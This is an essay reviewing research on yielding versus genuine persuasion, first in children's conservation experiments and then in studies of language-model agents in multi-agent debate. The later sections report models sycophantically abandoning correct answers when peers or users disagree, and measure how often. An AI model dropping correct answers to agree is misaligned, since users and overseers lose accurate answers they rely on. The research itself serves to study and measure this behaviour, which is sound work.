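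Participants can also give a poor explanation because they misunderstand the main question. In Grossen's interviews, the experimenter asked whether both people had the same amount of syrup to drink. Veronica said yes, "because we drink it all and so do you". She seems to have thought the question was about finishing the syrup. The experimenter explained that she meant how much syrup each of them would drink, and Veronica then said it was the same because she had put in the same. Within a minute, her reason had gone from irrelevant to something close to the identity argument, probably because she now understood the question and not because her understanding of quantity had changed.

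Yvan made the same mistake but got less help. His experimenter began a similar explanation, then returned to the original question. Yvan said "the same" again, couldn't say why, sighed, coughed and went quiet. Finally he said a sentence that Grossen reads as a change of answer. In the written French, it could also mean that if they drank everything there would be none left in the experimenter's glass, which is what he had been saying all along. The experimenter went on to the next item.

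Smedslund had described the general problem in 1970. A psychologist has to assume that a child understood the question as intended to decide whether the child is reasoning logically, but has to assume that the child is reasoning logically to decide how the child understood the question. If Veronica thought that the question was about finishing the drinks, then "the same, because we drink it all" is a logical answer. A scorer who calls it illogical is assuming that she understood the question as scripted. Smedslund advised presuming that people are logical and studying what they have understood.

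A tester can't eliminate this circularity completely but can reduce it by using problems on which different readings of the question lead to different answers. A child who thinks the question is about finishing the drinks should say "the same" even when one glass clearly holds twice as much. If she picks the glass with more, she is much less likely to be reading the question that way.

The tester can also supply part of the reason without meaning to. Suppose Nora says "because that one's thinner" and the tester replies, "So we've both got the same to drink?" Nora nods. This looks like a compensation argument, but Nora mentioned only the width, and the tester drew the conclusion. Piaget wrote of interviewing children that "it is so hard not to be suggestive".

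Sinclaire-Harding and colleagues, including Perret-Clermont, had the opposite difficulty when they interviewed 104 children aged 5 to 7 in Swiss and English schools. In the first interviews the children seldom gave supporting reasons and seemed reluctant to contradict the adult or one another, so the researchers changed the task into an activity in which children had to share the drink. They argue that the adult's questions, the other children and the habits of school all help shape what a child says in such an interview. Perret-Clermont, one of the psychologists who used children's arguments as evidence in the 1970s, thus now doubts that these arguments directly show what a child thinks, though she and her colleagues still collect them.

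### What a good reason can still show

These objections most weaken conclusions drawn from a missing or poor reason. A child can fail to explain herself because she is shy, because she misunderstood, or because she thinks the adult already knows. A reason that is specific, correct and new to her is harder to explain away. A tester's expectations might lead Nora to say something, but they are unlikely to make her say that the juice stands higher because the glass is thin, unless the tester has hinted at it.

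Comparing groups is also more reliable than judging a single child. If the same adult asks every child the same questions without knowing who had a partner, any hints should affect both groups about equally. A difference in the reasons the two groups give then needs some other explanation.

Some evidence also suggests that the reasons children give predict what they do next. In Parrat-Dayan and Bovet's experiment, the four children who answered correctly throughout had given the monkey good arguments. Six others kept their answer with the monkey but wavered on the standard test, and none of them had given such an argument. The numbers are tiny, but reasons given only to please the adult shouldn't have separated the children this well.

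Bovet and two colleagues had found something similar in 1981 with the chipped glass, using sweets instead of shells. At first, 26 of 32 children said the amounts were the same. After the game, the experimenter put one lot of sweets back in the original glass and the other in the taller, thinner one, then asked for a new answer and a reason. Eighteen of the 26 now said the amounts were different. All eight who kept their answer later solved a new problem with rows of counters, compared with only three of the 18 who had changed theirs. A split this extreme would occur by chance about once in 9,500 times.

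That comparison doesn't isolate the reasons, because the children also had to judge the glasses again without a game to distract them, and this alone may have separated those who understood from those who didn't. The three who changed their answer and then solved the new problem may be the sort of children Brainerd had in mind, who understood more than they could defend.

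## Signs of yielding during the interaction

A post-test records Nora's answer only after she has changed it, but a researcher who filmed her argument with Sam could try to observe the change as it happens. She seems to be giving in if she mutters "fine, the same" and reaches for her glass, and to have understood if she says "oh, it's only higher because it's thin!" Psychologists have tried to turn such impressions into evidence by recording who wins, sorting conversations into types, and asking people how they dealt with a disagreement.

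### Who wins the argument

When a child who conserves has to agree on an answer with one who doesn't, the pair usually settles on the conserver's answer. Silverman and Geiringer found this in 1973, although some of their conservers gave in, and Scott Miller and Celia Brownell found it again in 1975. But the conservers might be the children who usually get their way. A non-conserver who is used to following a particular classmate in the playground may also go along with his answer about juice.

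To check whether conservers won because they were socially dominant, Miller and Brownell also had the pairs settle questions unrelated to conservation. Dominance should have helped the conservers win those arguments too, but they had no similar advantage. Their success therefore seems to have come from the conservation problem and not from their standing with the other child.

Even so, the non-conservers may have been deferring to the conservers' certainty, as Tudge's explanation suggests, rather than following their reasoning. A child who is sure about juice may be much less sure about other questions the pair has to settle. A stricter check would use questions on which one child is equally certain but wrong, as Tudge's balance beam task partly did.

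Smith compared non-conservers who worked with adults to those who worked with other children. If the non-conservers were mainly deferring, those who worked with adults should have gained more, since they presumably see an adult as more likely to be right than another child. Smith found no difference. This is only weak evidence against deference, because each non-conserver faced two conservers who agreed with each other, and two confident classmates may be as hard to doubt as two adults.

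### Four kinds of conversation

Two non-conservers can lose the same argument in different ways, so later researchers studied how the children talked. In *Social relations and cognitive development*, Psaltis and Duveen (2006) gave the juice task to 184 children in Cyprus, aged six and a half to seven and a half. Each non-conserver worked with a conserver of the same or the other sex, and the two had to discuss their conflicting answers and agree on one.

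Psaltis and Duveen sorted the conversations into four types. In the first, the pair settled on the wrong answer. In the second, the non-conserver accepted the right answer without resistance. In the third, the non-conserver defended their own answer before agreeing, and in the fourth, they said something that showed they had grasped the partner's point. The type of conversation was strongly related to progress between the pre-test and the post-test. Children who had openly recognised the point did best, while those who had offered no resistance were less likely to progress.

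The best type of conversation is partly a test result already, so it is less useful than it first seems as a way to detect compliance before the post-test. If Nora says during the argument that the juice is only higher because the glass is thin, she has given a reason that many scorers would accept at a post-test, and it is hardly surprising if she gives a good reason again later. Comparing children who resisted with those who didn't is more informative, because a child can defend a wrong answer without showing any understanding of the right one.

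Even there, the talk may not have caused the difference. A child who has thought about the problem has more to say in defence of her answer, and may also be readier to learn. She would then resist more and progress more, even if resisting did not help her. Conversely, shyness could make a child both quiet with her partner and reluctant to explain herself to the tester.

The partner also affects how the conversation goes. In *Conservation and conversation types* (2007), a further analysis with 226 children, Psaltis and Duveen found that both conservers and non-conservers contributed differently in different types of conversation, and that these contributions were related to the non-conserver's progress. In *On Genesis*, Psaltis distinguishes between recognising the other child as someone who thinks and recognising them only instrumentally, roughly as someone whose agreement one needs. If Sam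 just wants Nora to say "the same" so that they can drink, he has no reason to find out why she disagrees, and her quick agreement reflects his behaviour as much as hers.

### Boys who know and girls who don't

Psaltis and Duveen's results on gender are useful because they don't depend entirely on which children happened to resist. Experimenters can't control how a child argues, but they can choose her partner. Pairs tended towards compliance when the boy knew the answer to the conservation problem and the girl didn't, while the conversation gave more opportunity for new understanding when only the girl knew it.

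Psaltis attributes this to the expectations about gender that the children brought to the task. *On Genesis* describes a culture in Cyprus that favours passive femininity and gives males more control over objects. A boy who conserves therefore has two advantages over a girl who doesn't, his knowledge and his gender, and she can end the disagreement by deferring to him as they both expect. If she is the conserver, her knowledge conflicts with those expectations, and neither child can settle the matter just by falling into a familiar role. *Communication and the construction of knowledge or transmission of belief* (2005) makes the more general claim that some conversations lead to knowledge and others merely pass on a belief.

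Psaltis tested the idea with the village task in *The constructive role of gender asymmetry in social interaction* (2011). The 264 first-graders worked in same-sex or mixed pairs, or alone as a control, and took an immediate and a delayed post-test. The type of pair was again related to how the children communicated and what they learned. *Identity and influence in children's social interactions* similarly reports that identity can obstruct the communication and acceptance of arguments. Children in other places or decades may have other expectations, so this pattern may not hold for them, but it shows that the same good argument can have a different effect depending on who makes it.

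If an experimenter assigns partners at random, and girls who work with a conserving boy progress less than girls who work with a conserving girl, the girls' own ability can't easily explain the difference. Yielding might explain it, but boys might also give girls poorer explanations, or take over the glasses so that girls have less chance to try things out. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could have boys and girls deliver the same scripted explanation and compare what their partners say and learn.

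### Too little arguing and too much

A child who gives in at once should produce few disagreements, so counting them may be a simpler way to spot yielding. But in the 1986 study by Bearison, Magzamen and Filardo, only children with five to eight explained conflicts outperformed the control group, so more conflict was not always better.

Children with few conflicts may have given in early, and those with many may have been repeating a quarrel that neither child was trying to resolve. This reading is reasonable, but the limits of five and eight conflicts can't serve as a general rule, because a longer session or a harder problem would produce more conflicts. A researcher who chooses the limits after seeing the results will also tend to find a range that fits them.

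Buchs and colleagues cite other experiments in which children gained more when the conflict was intense and unavoidable. This seems to contradict the idea that too much conflict is harmful, unless the effect depends on whether the partners keep returning to the problem. Two children can repeat "it is" and "it isn't" nine times without adding anything after the first exchange.

A low count of disagreements isn't a reliable sign of yielding either. Studies by Dalzon and by Gilly, Fraisse and Roux, reviewed by Buchs and colleagues, indicate that a partner can unsettle a child's view of a problem without openly opposing it. Suppose Sam silently holds the two glasses side by side, and Nora stops mid-sentence. A coder would find no disagreement in the transcript, although Nora may have begun to doubt her answer at that moment.

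*The Personal and Social Dimensions of Peer Learning*, You-kyung Lee's 2017 dissertation, describes a better sign in its review of research on discussion. People in a constructive argument often make many concessions, but they give reasons for them. In what some researchers call consensus dialogue, people accept the first view put forward. A coder using this distinction would record whether Nora says what persuaded her, not how soon she agrees. She might still have a reason she doesn't mention, since Sam is unlikely to ask for one once she agrees.

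### Three ways of handling a disagreement

Social psychologists who continued the Geneva work have mostly studied adults, who can report what they were trying to do. Buchs and colleagues distinguished people who focus on the task from people who focus on who is more competent. In *Performance goals in conflictual social interactions*, Sommet and colleagues (2014) split the concern with competence into two, making three ways of handling a disagreement in all. The items below come from questionnaires that ask people to rate how much they did each thing when they disagreed with a partner.

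| Way of handling it | What the person is trying to do | An item from the questionnaire | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Find out which answer is right and why | "Try to think of a solution that could integrate both points of view?" | Questions, tests, reasons on both sides |
| Competitive | Prove to be the more competent one | "Try to show your partner was wrong?" | Repeated contradiction and no concessions |
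| Protective | Avoid looking incompetent | "Comply with his/her proposition?" | Quick agreement |

Protective handling is the closest of these to compliance, but its scale covers more than compliance. On another item, people rated how far they thought their partner was "certainly more correct than you", which describes deference. On a third, they rated how far they agreed with their partner's way of seeing things, and someone who had been thoroughly convinced could answer "very much". A person who scores high on all three has yielded in some sense, but the score doesn't show whether she believed what she agreed to.

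People's answers fall into the expected groups. Darnon, Muller and colleagues found in 2006 that answers to the epistemic items formed one group and answers to the competitive items another, and Sommet and colleagues later found the same separation between competitive and protective items. These results show that people see these as different kinds of behaviour, but not that they report their own behaviour accurately. Someone who gave in to avoid embarrassment may well remember being persuaded, because that is more flattering. The participants in the 2006 study had also only imagined a discussion with someone who disagreed.

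### Changing the goal or the tone

Experiments avoid part of this problem because the experimenter can change participants' goals and measure the effect on their learning. Some participants read that it was important to understand the material and that "you are here to learn" (a mastery goal). Others read that they should perform better than most students (a performance-approach goal) or avoid performing worse than most (a performance-avoidance goal).

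In Sommet and colleagues' third study, people's goals affected how they said they responded to conflict. Perceiving more conflict was more closely associated with competitive handling among those who had to outdo others, and with protective handling among those who had to avoid doing worse. In 2015 Sommet, Darnon and Butera found that these links were stronger when the partner was more competent, and found them with measures of behaviour as well as questionnaires. The behavioural measures make it less likely that participants were merely giving flattering accounts of themselves.

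Darnon, Butera and Harackiewicz reported in 2007 that people whose partner disagreed with them learned more if they had a mastery goal than if they had a performance-approach goal or no set goal. The goals made no such difference when the partner agreed. A mastery goal therefore doesn't seem to have worked simply by making people study harder, since that should have helped them whether or not their partner agreed.

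Another experiment from the same year, by Darnon, Harackiewicz and colleagues, compared the two performance goals. People who were trying to do better than others learned more than people who were trying not to do worse when their partner agreed with them, but both groups learned poorly when their partner disagreed. So Nora may fail the post-test because she gave in to protect herself or, just as possibly, because she spent the argument trying to beat Sam and paid no attention to what he said. A researcher who counted every failure as compliance would misclassify children who never yielded.

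Darnon, Doll and Butera varied the partner's tone instead of the participant's goal. Pairs of students read a text and believed they were exchanging answers by computer, but the experimenters had written the disagreeing replies. Some students received replies that began "I wonder whether the answer should be", while others received "I think you are wrong. The answer is". Students who got the milder replies did better on a later learning test.

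This is stronger evidence than a correlation between talk and progress, because the experimenters controlled what the partner wrote. It shows that framing a disagreement as a contest of competence can reduce learning, but not that it does so by making people comply. The blunter reply also presents its answer as settled, whereas "I wonder" leaves the question open, which may prompt more thought. A third version, tentative about the answer but rude about the student's ability, would help to separate the effect of questioning the student's competence from the effect of sounding certain.

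### Going along without feeling a contradiction

All three ways of handling a disagreement depend on the person noticing it. Lee proposes a fourth, called concurrence-seeking epistemic regulation, in which students comply with others' views "without experiencing any contradiction". As in protective handling, students who don't feel very competent agree quickly. But they see the partner as being on their side and don't want to mislead anyone, whereas students who are protecting themselves see the partner as a rival and don't want to look stupid.

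Lee tested the idea with questionnaires in three studies. In a pilot study of 201 people and a second study of 504, participants read descriptions of working with another employee. The third study asked 254 undergraduates about group work in a real course. Responses in all three supported treating this kind of agreement as separate from protective handling. Among the undergraduates, seeing the group as cooperative was associated with less of both kinds of yielding, especially for students who felt competent. Students who worked through differences constructively had the best results for engagement and critical reasoning, though neither measures whether anyone's answer improved.

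Part of Lee's description is hard to reconcile with the rest. A student who keeps quiet because her answer might confuse the others must have noticed that it differs from theirs. She may notice the difference but not feel it as a conflict because she immediately assumes she is wrong, in which case she is deferring rather than complying.

The distinction matters when coding recordings because the two motives can produce the same words. Lee notes that researchers on argumentation haven't clearly separated them, and that categories such as "cumulative talk", in which people build on each other's contributions without criticising them, may contain both. If Nora said "yes, you're right" after four seconds, the recording wouldn't show whether she was afraid of looking silly or trusted Sam.

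### When outward yielding and private change come apart

In some experiments, the people who yielded most visibly were not the ones whose thinking changed. *Social influence dynamics in aptitude tasks* (Quiamzade and Mugny, 2001) describes one such experiment, published by Maggi, Butera and Mugny in 1996. Volunteers in Geneva, aged 13 to 55, first estimated the lengths of some lines. The experimenters then gave each of them a false ability score, either 24 or 78 out of 100.

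Next, the participants estimated 12 more lines, which averaged about 20 centimetres. They saw the answers of another person, whose score was also supposedly either 24 or 78 and whose estimates averaged 9 centimetres. Shorter estimates by the participants showed outward influence. To test whether their thinking had also changed, the experimenters asked each participant to draw a line 8 centimetres long. Anyone who had really accepted that a 20-centimetre line measures 9 centimetres would think of a centimetre as more than twice its true length, and so would draw a line of nearly 18 centimetres. A smaller shift in the same direction would show partial acceptance.

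People with a low score followed the high-scoring source most clearly in their estimates, but the lines they drew did not differ significantly from those of a control group. Only one group drew significantly longer lines, the people with a low score who had seen the answers of someone with an equally low score. Quiamzade and Mugny's explanation is that a person who feels incompetent can copy an expert and stop thinking. With a partner who seems no better, neither answer is safe, so the person has to examine both. (Cues about who is speaking can also sway language models, which a later section covers.)

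The drawings suggest that the expert did not change people's minds and the other source did, whereas the estimates alone would have suggested the opposite. This fits the Geneva finding that six-year-olds can gain little from an expert partner who imposes the answer. However, it comes from a single experiment, and the people whose idea of a centimetre changed ended up with a less accurate one. The experiment also used a written answer from a stranger, with no conversation.

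People can learn by copying an expert. Quiamzade and Mugny distinguish imitation that serves to repair self-esteem from imitation that serves to learn, though both look the same initially. In the first kind, the partner's competence feels like a threat, and adopting the answer removes that threat, so the person has no reason to keep working on the problem. In the second, the person treats the answer as a way into the problem and works on it enough to use it elsewhere. By the same theory, people who feel competent may reject a competent partner's answer to defend their own standing, so holding out doesn't prove independent judgement.

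### How far a sign can be trusted for one child

A sign of yielding can be clearly related to progress across a whole study and still be a poor guide to whether any one child has changed. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-conservers accept their partner's answer without resistance, and 30% of them later pass a good post-test. The other 40 resist before agreeing, and 60% of them pass. That difference would be statistically significant. But a researcher who labelled the first group compliant and the second changed would be wrong about 34 of the 100 children, including 18 who gave way quietly and then passed and 16 who resisted and then failed.

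Some of those 18 may have understood at once and seen no reason to argue. Others may have given in first and worked the problem out afterwards, as the delayed gains in several studies suggest children can. Nora could say "the same" to end the quarrel without believing it, then notice at supper that her milk stands higher in a thin glass. A researcher could correctly read her answer to Sam as compliance and still miss what she learned from the disagreement.

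Private answers during the interaction would help show when a child's answer changed. An experimenter could pause the conversation every minute or so and have each child point to an answer that only the experimenter can see, much as Haun and Tomasello did with picture books. If Nora says "the same" aloud but still points to the tall glass, she is complying at that moment. If she starts pointing to "the same" while still arguing for the tall glass, she is defending an answer she has already given up. The pauses would give her a reason to reconsider, so some pairs would have to argue without them for comparison. Even if Nora privately points to the right answer, she may only be trusting Sam.

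## Language-model agents: separating peer influence from reconsideration

Researchers can't observe how a child would have answered a week later if she had never met the peer who disagreed with her, so they compare her with other children, who differ from her. They can come closer to the missing comparison with a language model. They can save an agent's first answer, show it to the agent with its peers' answers, and then return to the same saved answer and ask again without any peers. Nothing from one run carries over to the other.

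Without that second run, a researcher who counts every change after a debate as conformity includes all the changes that would have happened anyway.

### Three runs from one answer

Hao and colleagues run each agent three times from the same first answer. In the no-peer control, the prompt contains the question, the options, the agent's previous answer and a request to reconsider. The answers-only condition adds the answers of four peers, and the third condition also adds the reasoning each peer wrote. The request to reconsider has the same wording in all three, and none of the prompts mentions a majority or how reliable the peers are. The agent sees its earlier answer but not its earlier reasoning, so the only reasoning it sees in the third condition is its peers'.

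The main experiment used five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to physics. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of these lacked data from the later runs, which left 1,040 questions with five agents each, or 5,200 agent-question pairs.

| What the agent did | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
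|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer in the no-peer control | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer in the control, but adopted a peer's after seeing answers only | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept its answer in both of those runs, but adopted a peer's after seeing reasoning too | 487 | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer in the control and later changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Kept its answer in all three runs | 1,687 | 32.4% |

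Most of the 143 are agents that moved to an answer no peer had given.

Hao and colleagues reserve the term "strict conformity" for the 960 pairs in the second row. They calculate its rate after excluding the 1,923 pairs that changed without peers, because a further change in those pairs can't be attributed to the peers. Strict conformity occurred in 960 of the remaining 3,277 pairs, or 29.3%. The rate was almost the same on GPQA-Diamond, a smaller set of graduate-level science questions.

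Without the control, peer influence would look larger. In the answers-only condition, 2,436 agents changed their answer, or 47% of all pairs, but more than half of them (1,342) had also changed in the control.

### Right to wrong and wrong to right

Corrections, new errors and moves between wrong answers were all common, with or without peers.

| When the answer changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
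|---|---|---|---|
| In the no-peer control | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers (strict conformity) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after seeing peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

These counts depend on how many answers were right to begin with. In the control, agents started with 1,918 right answers and 3,282 wrong ones. They lost 452 of the right answers (24%) and corrected 727 of the wrong ones (22%). Accuracy on these questions rose from 36.9% to 42.2% mainly because there were more wrong answers to correct, so the counts don't show that GPT-4o is good at finding its own mistakes.

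An agent can adopt a right answer from its peers only if at least one of them has given it. Of the 1,811 agents that started wrong and kept their answer in the control, 891 had no correct peer. Of the other 920, 349 (38%) adopted the right answer. Of the 1,466 agents that started right and kept their answer in the control, 295 (20%) adopted a wrong one.

That comparison still isn't fair, because the agents that started right had more support from their peers. Three of their four peers agreed with them in 52% of cases, compared with 29% for agents that started wrong and had a correct peer. Hao and colleagues therefore calculated the rates separately for each level of support, then averaged them using the same weights for both groups.

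| Peers who shared the agent's first answer | Right to wrong, answers only | Wrong to right, answers only | Right to wrong, with reasoning | Wrong to right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| One | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Two | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| Three | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |
| Weighted average | 24.4% | 33.1% | 32.1% | 40.4% |

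Helpful adoption was 8.75 percentage points more common than harmful adoption when agents saw only answers, and 8.33 points more common when they also saw reasoning. Both differences were statistically significant.

In the third condition, agents adopted both good and bad answers more often, by seven or eight points. If they had used the peers' reasoning to tell good answers from bad ones, the gap between the two rates should have widened. The reasoning made agents more willing to change their answers but, on average, no better at choosing when to do so. It was especially harmful to agents that were right and had no peer who agreed with them. There were only 98 such agents, but 94 gave up the right answer after reading four peers argue for wrong ones.

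### What happened to the vote

People who run debates usually care about the group's answer, which in this experiment was the majority vote. The vote was right on 76.22% of the 4,900 questions before any agent reconsidered. It was right on 77.35% after agents reconsidered alone, 77.18% after they saw peers' answers, and 77.35% after they saw peers' reasoning as well. The full debate used 57% more tokens (the units of text that models read and write) than reconsidering alone.

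On the disputed questions, individual agents gave the right answer 45.9% of the time after reading their peers' reasoning, compared with 42.2% in the control. But these individual gains don't always improve the group's vote. If three of five agents are already right, the vote stays the same when the other two join them, but losing one of the three can make it wrong. Compared with the control, the peers' reasoning changed 107 votes from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, so the number of correct votes was the same.

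The exact tie is a coincidence, and the experiment can't rule out a small effect. Across all 4,900 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.59 points to a gain of 0.59, but the agents were unanimous on most of those questions. As a share of the 1,040 disputed questions, the same interval allows for a gain or loss of almost three points.

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) found that seeing peers' responses can make a panel's majority vote more accurate. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, they had three copies of a model debate for three rounds, then reran the copies from the same first answers without showing them one another's responses. Across 12 multiple-choice settings, the private version was 1.44 to 4.81 points less accurate. Much of this gap came from ties, which the researchers counted as wrong. When they instead gave ties the credit that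 a random choice between the tied answers would earn, the private version ranged from 1.62 points worse to 0.38 points better. Peers therefore helped partly by getting the copies to agree on an answer, which a panel of three needs for a majority.

The same study also tested models that reason at length before answering. In all eleven runs with these models, private revision produced fewer right answers than debate, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The largest difference was on hard mathematics problems, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered 50 fewer of 1,324 correctly without peers. The study differs from that of Hao and colleagues in the models, the group size and the number of rounds, and any of these could explain why peers helped in one study but not the other.

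### How firm is the 29.3%?

How often a model changes its answer without peer input depends on the wording of the prompt. Hao and colleagues tested this on GPQA-Diamond by showing GPT-4o its previous answer and asking it to respond again. It changed its answer in 8.8% of cases when told "Please answer this question again" and in 16.7% when told "Please reconsider this question." An experimenter who used the first wording in the control and the second in the debate would mistakenly attribute to peers the changes caused by the word "reconsider". Using the same wording in both avoids this error, but the measured rate still applies only to that wording. When the researchers rephrased their debate prompt without changing its meaning, strict conformity on these questions fell from 29.2% to 25.6%.

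Differences between models are much larger. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers in the control, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so the peers seem to have steadied it. But its strict-conformity rate works out at about 39%, the highest of the three models, because that rate covers only the quarter of pairs that stayed stable in the control. Subtracting the control rate from the peer rate would miss this conformity. Both results could occur if an agent tends to keep its answer when it sees that a peer agrees and to change it when it sees that several disagree.

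The definition also leaves out some agents that peers may have influenced. In the answers-only condition, agents adopted a peer's answer in 2,141 pairs, but only 960 of these count as strict conformity. The other 1,181 had also changed in the control. Of all pairs that changed in the control, 61% adopted a peer's answer, about twice the rate among stable pairs. An agent that can't settle on an answer may be the easiest to sway. But it may also have reached the same answer without help, especially since its peers are copies of the same model and likely to give similar answers.

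An agent can also be wrongly counted as a conformist, because each agent went through the control only once. Suppose an agent changes its answer half the time when asked to reconsider, whatever its peers say. In a quarter of cases, it will keep its answer in the control but change it in the answers-only condition. If the new answer matches a peer's, the agent will count as a conformist.

The published counts include 1,094 pairs in which the agent kept its answer in the control but changed it after seeing peers' answers, and 581 in which it did the reverse. These numbers would be about equal if peers had no effect, and they clearly aren't, so peers had some effect. But several hundred of the 1,094 changes could be ordinary variation between runs. Subtracting 581 from 1,094 wouldn't reliably correct for this, because in some of the 581 pairs a peer's agreement may have led the agent to keep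 its answer.

Repeating both runs many times would largely solve the problem. If an agent moves from C to B in 30 of 100 runs without peers and in 45 of 100 runs with peers who chose B, the peers raised the chance of that change by about 15 percentage points. The researcher can estimate this effect without deciding whether any single change was conformity. Repeated runs would take far more compute than one run per condition, which is presumably why few people do them for thousands of questions.

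### Measuring the model's uncertainty first

One group has used repeated runs for half of this comparison. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked most of their models each question 100 times before anyone objected to the answer. They summarised the spread of answers as an entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. If all 100 runs give the same answer, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is 1 bit.

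The model then answered a shorter version of the question with four options. A user suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong, and the model had to keep its answer or switch. The pressure came from a user rather than peer agents, but the measurement problem is the same.

Averaged over seven models, the switch rate on economics questions was 10.1% when a model's earlier answers had all agreed (H = 0) and 37.6% when they had not (H > 0). For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. The differences were smaller on medical questions, where models switched in 24.5% to 29.0% of cases even when their earlier answers had all agreed.

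Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and switching at any higher entropy "uncertainty-driven conformity". They are right that a single switch rate hides this difference, but "pure sycophancy" is too strong a label, because a model that always gives the same answer can still treat a user's objection as evidence. They found that models at zero entropy switched more often when the user seemed to be an expert and when the suggestion was plausible. Sycophancy might produce this pattern, but so would deference to someone likely to know better. The experiment also did not include a run in which the model reconsidered without hearing a suggestion, so some of the switches may be a response to the invitation to switch.

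### Measures without a no-peer control

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. One of their measures, the disagreement collapse rate, covers debates that begin with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right. It is the share of these debates that fail to end with everyone agreeing on the right answer. The rate was 86% when two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated common-sense questions.

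A debate counts as a collapse if the agent with the right answer gives way to the one with the wrong answer, but also if both keep their answers to the end. A high rate can therefore come from stubbornness as well as sycophancy, even though the measure's name suggests that agents gave in.

Yao and colleagues also measured how often agents abandon a right answer during a disagreement, and had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each agent reasoned independently or echoed the others. They compared the accuracy of debates with that of a single agent, but not with that of the same agents reconsidering alone. In Hao and colleagues' control, GPT-4o abandoned 24% of its right answers with no peer to agree with, so counting abandoned right answers will overstate sycophancy.

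Their strongest evidence comes from changing the agents' instructions. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy. In debates without a judge, groups made up entirely of peacemakers did worst, and mixed groups did best. This shows that agreeableness can damage a debate when agents are instructed to be agreeable, but not how much of the damage in an ordinary debate comes from agreeableness.

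*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports experiments in which three agents debated for two rounds and more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28% on general-knowledge questions. The baseline is again a vote on the first answers, so the drop could come from the peers' influence or from the request for "an updated answer".

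Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it. Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign of social influence, and Hao and colleagues' experiments support them by showing the same pattern among agents that were stable without peers. But an answer that no peer shares is often one the model rarely gives, so the agent might well have dropped it even without peer influence.

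Wynn and colleagues then tried to remove the motive for agreeing by telling the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The agents did not keep correct answers more often, and in many cases they abandoned more of them than before. If they had been giving up answers they could tell were right in order to agree, the new goal should have helped. An agent that treats its peers' answers as evidence has no reason to behave differently when the prompt asks it to be correct, so the result fits that explanation. However, a sentence about payoffs may be too weak to override a habit from training. Wynn and colleagues conclude that sycophancy alone can't explain the failures.

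### Peers with nothing relevant to say

Adding peers' reasoning to a prompt also makes it longer, and long prompts can disrupt a model whatever they contain. *The Cost of Consensus* therefore includes two controls. In one, agents reconsider alone, and in the other, they receive reasoning about different problems, presented as if it came from peers. The table gives the accuracy of the ten agents' final vote.

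| Model and questions | Reconsidered alone | Read reasoning about other problems | Read peers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
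| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

Ministral's mathematics score fell 28 points when it was shown its peers' reasoning. It fell 17 points when the reasoning was about other problems and so contained no relevant answer to conform to. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the extra text rather than conformity. However, a worked solution to another problem can also suggest a useful method, which may be why Qwen did slightly better in mathematics when shown the unrelated reasoning.

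In mathematics, Qwen agents abandoned 6.9% of their right answers after reading their peers, 6.2% when they reconsidered alone, and 7.1% after reading about other problems. Without the last two rates for comparison, the 6.9% might be mistaken for the effect of peer pressure.

The study's main measure, "modal sycophancy", is less informative. The paper describes it as the rate at which agents abandon their own reasoning for the most common peer answer. Qwen's rate on the exam questions reached 85.5% but was 25.4% with irrelevant peers, about what chance would produce on questions with four options. This suggests that the measure counts any match with the most common answer, even when an agent gave that answer from the start. On a typical question, 87% of the agents already agreed before the debate began. A larger Qwen model had a modal sycophancy rate of 95.4% in mathematics, yet it abandoned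 none of its right answers.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, used a similar control with much newer models, on survey questions that have no correct answer. To see how much an argument weakened an agent's support for its earlier position, Qian replaced the argument with neutral filler of about the same length. After a peer pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B usually went from completely agreeing with its earlier statement to mostly agreeing, while another model, Inkling, rarely changed its level of agreement.

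Agents in these debates switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns. They reported strong agreement with their peer in 71% to 96% of replies when prompted to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when prompted to be hostile. A researcher who counted expressions of agreement as yielding would find a lot of it in debates where few agents changed their answers.

### What the direction of a change can't show

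An agent that moves to the right answer has not necessarily reasoned its way there, as another experiment by Hao and colleagues shows. They took 250 questions on which an agent had started with a wrong answer and kept it in the control. They then showed the agent made-up answers from its four peers, with no reasoning attached.

| Peers who gave the right answer | Agents that ended with the right answer |
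|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

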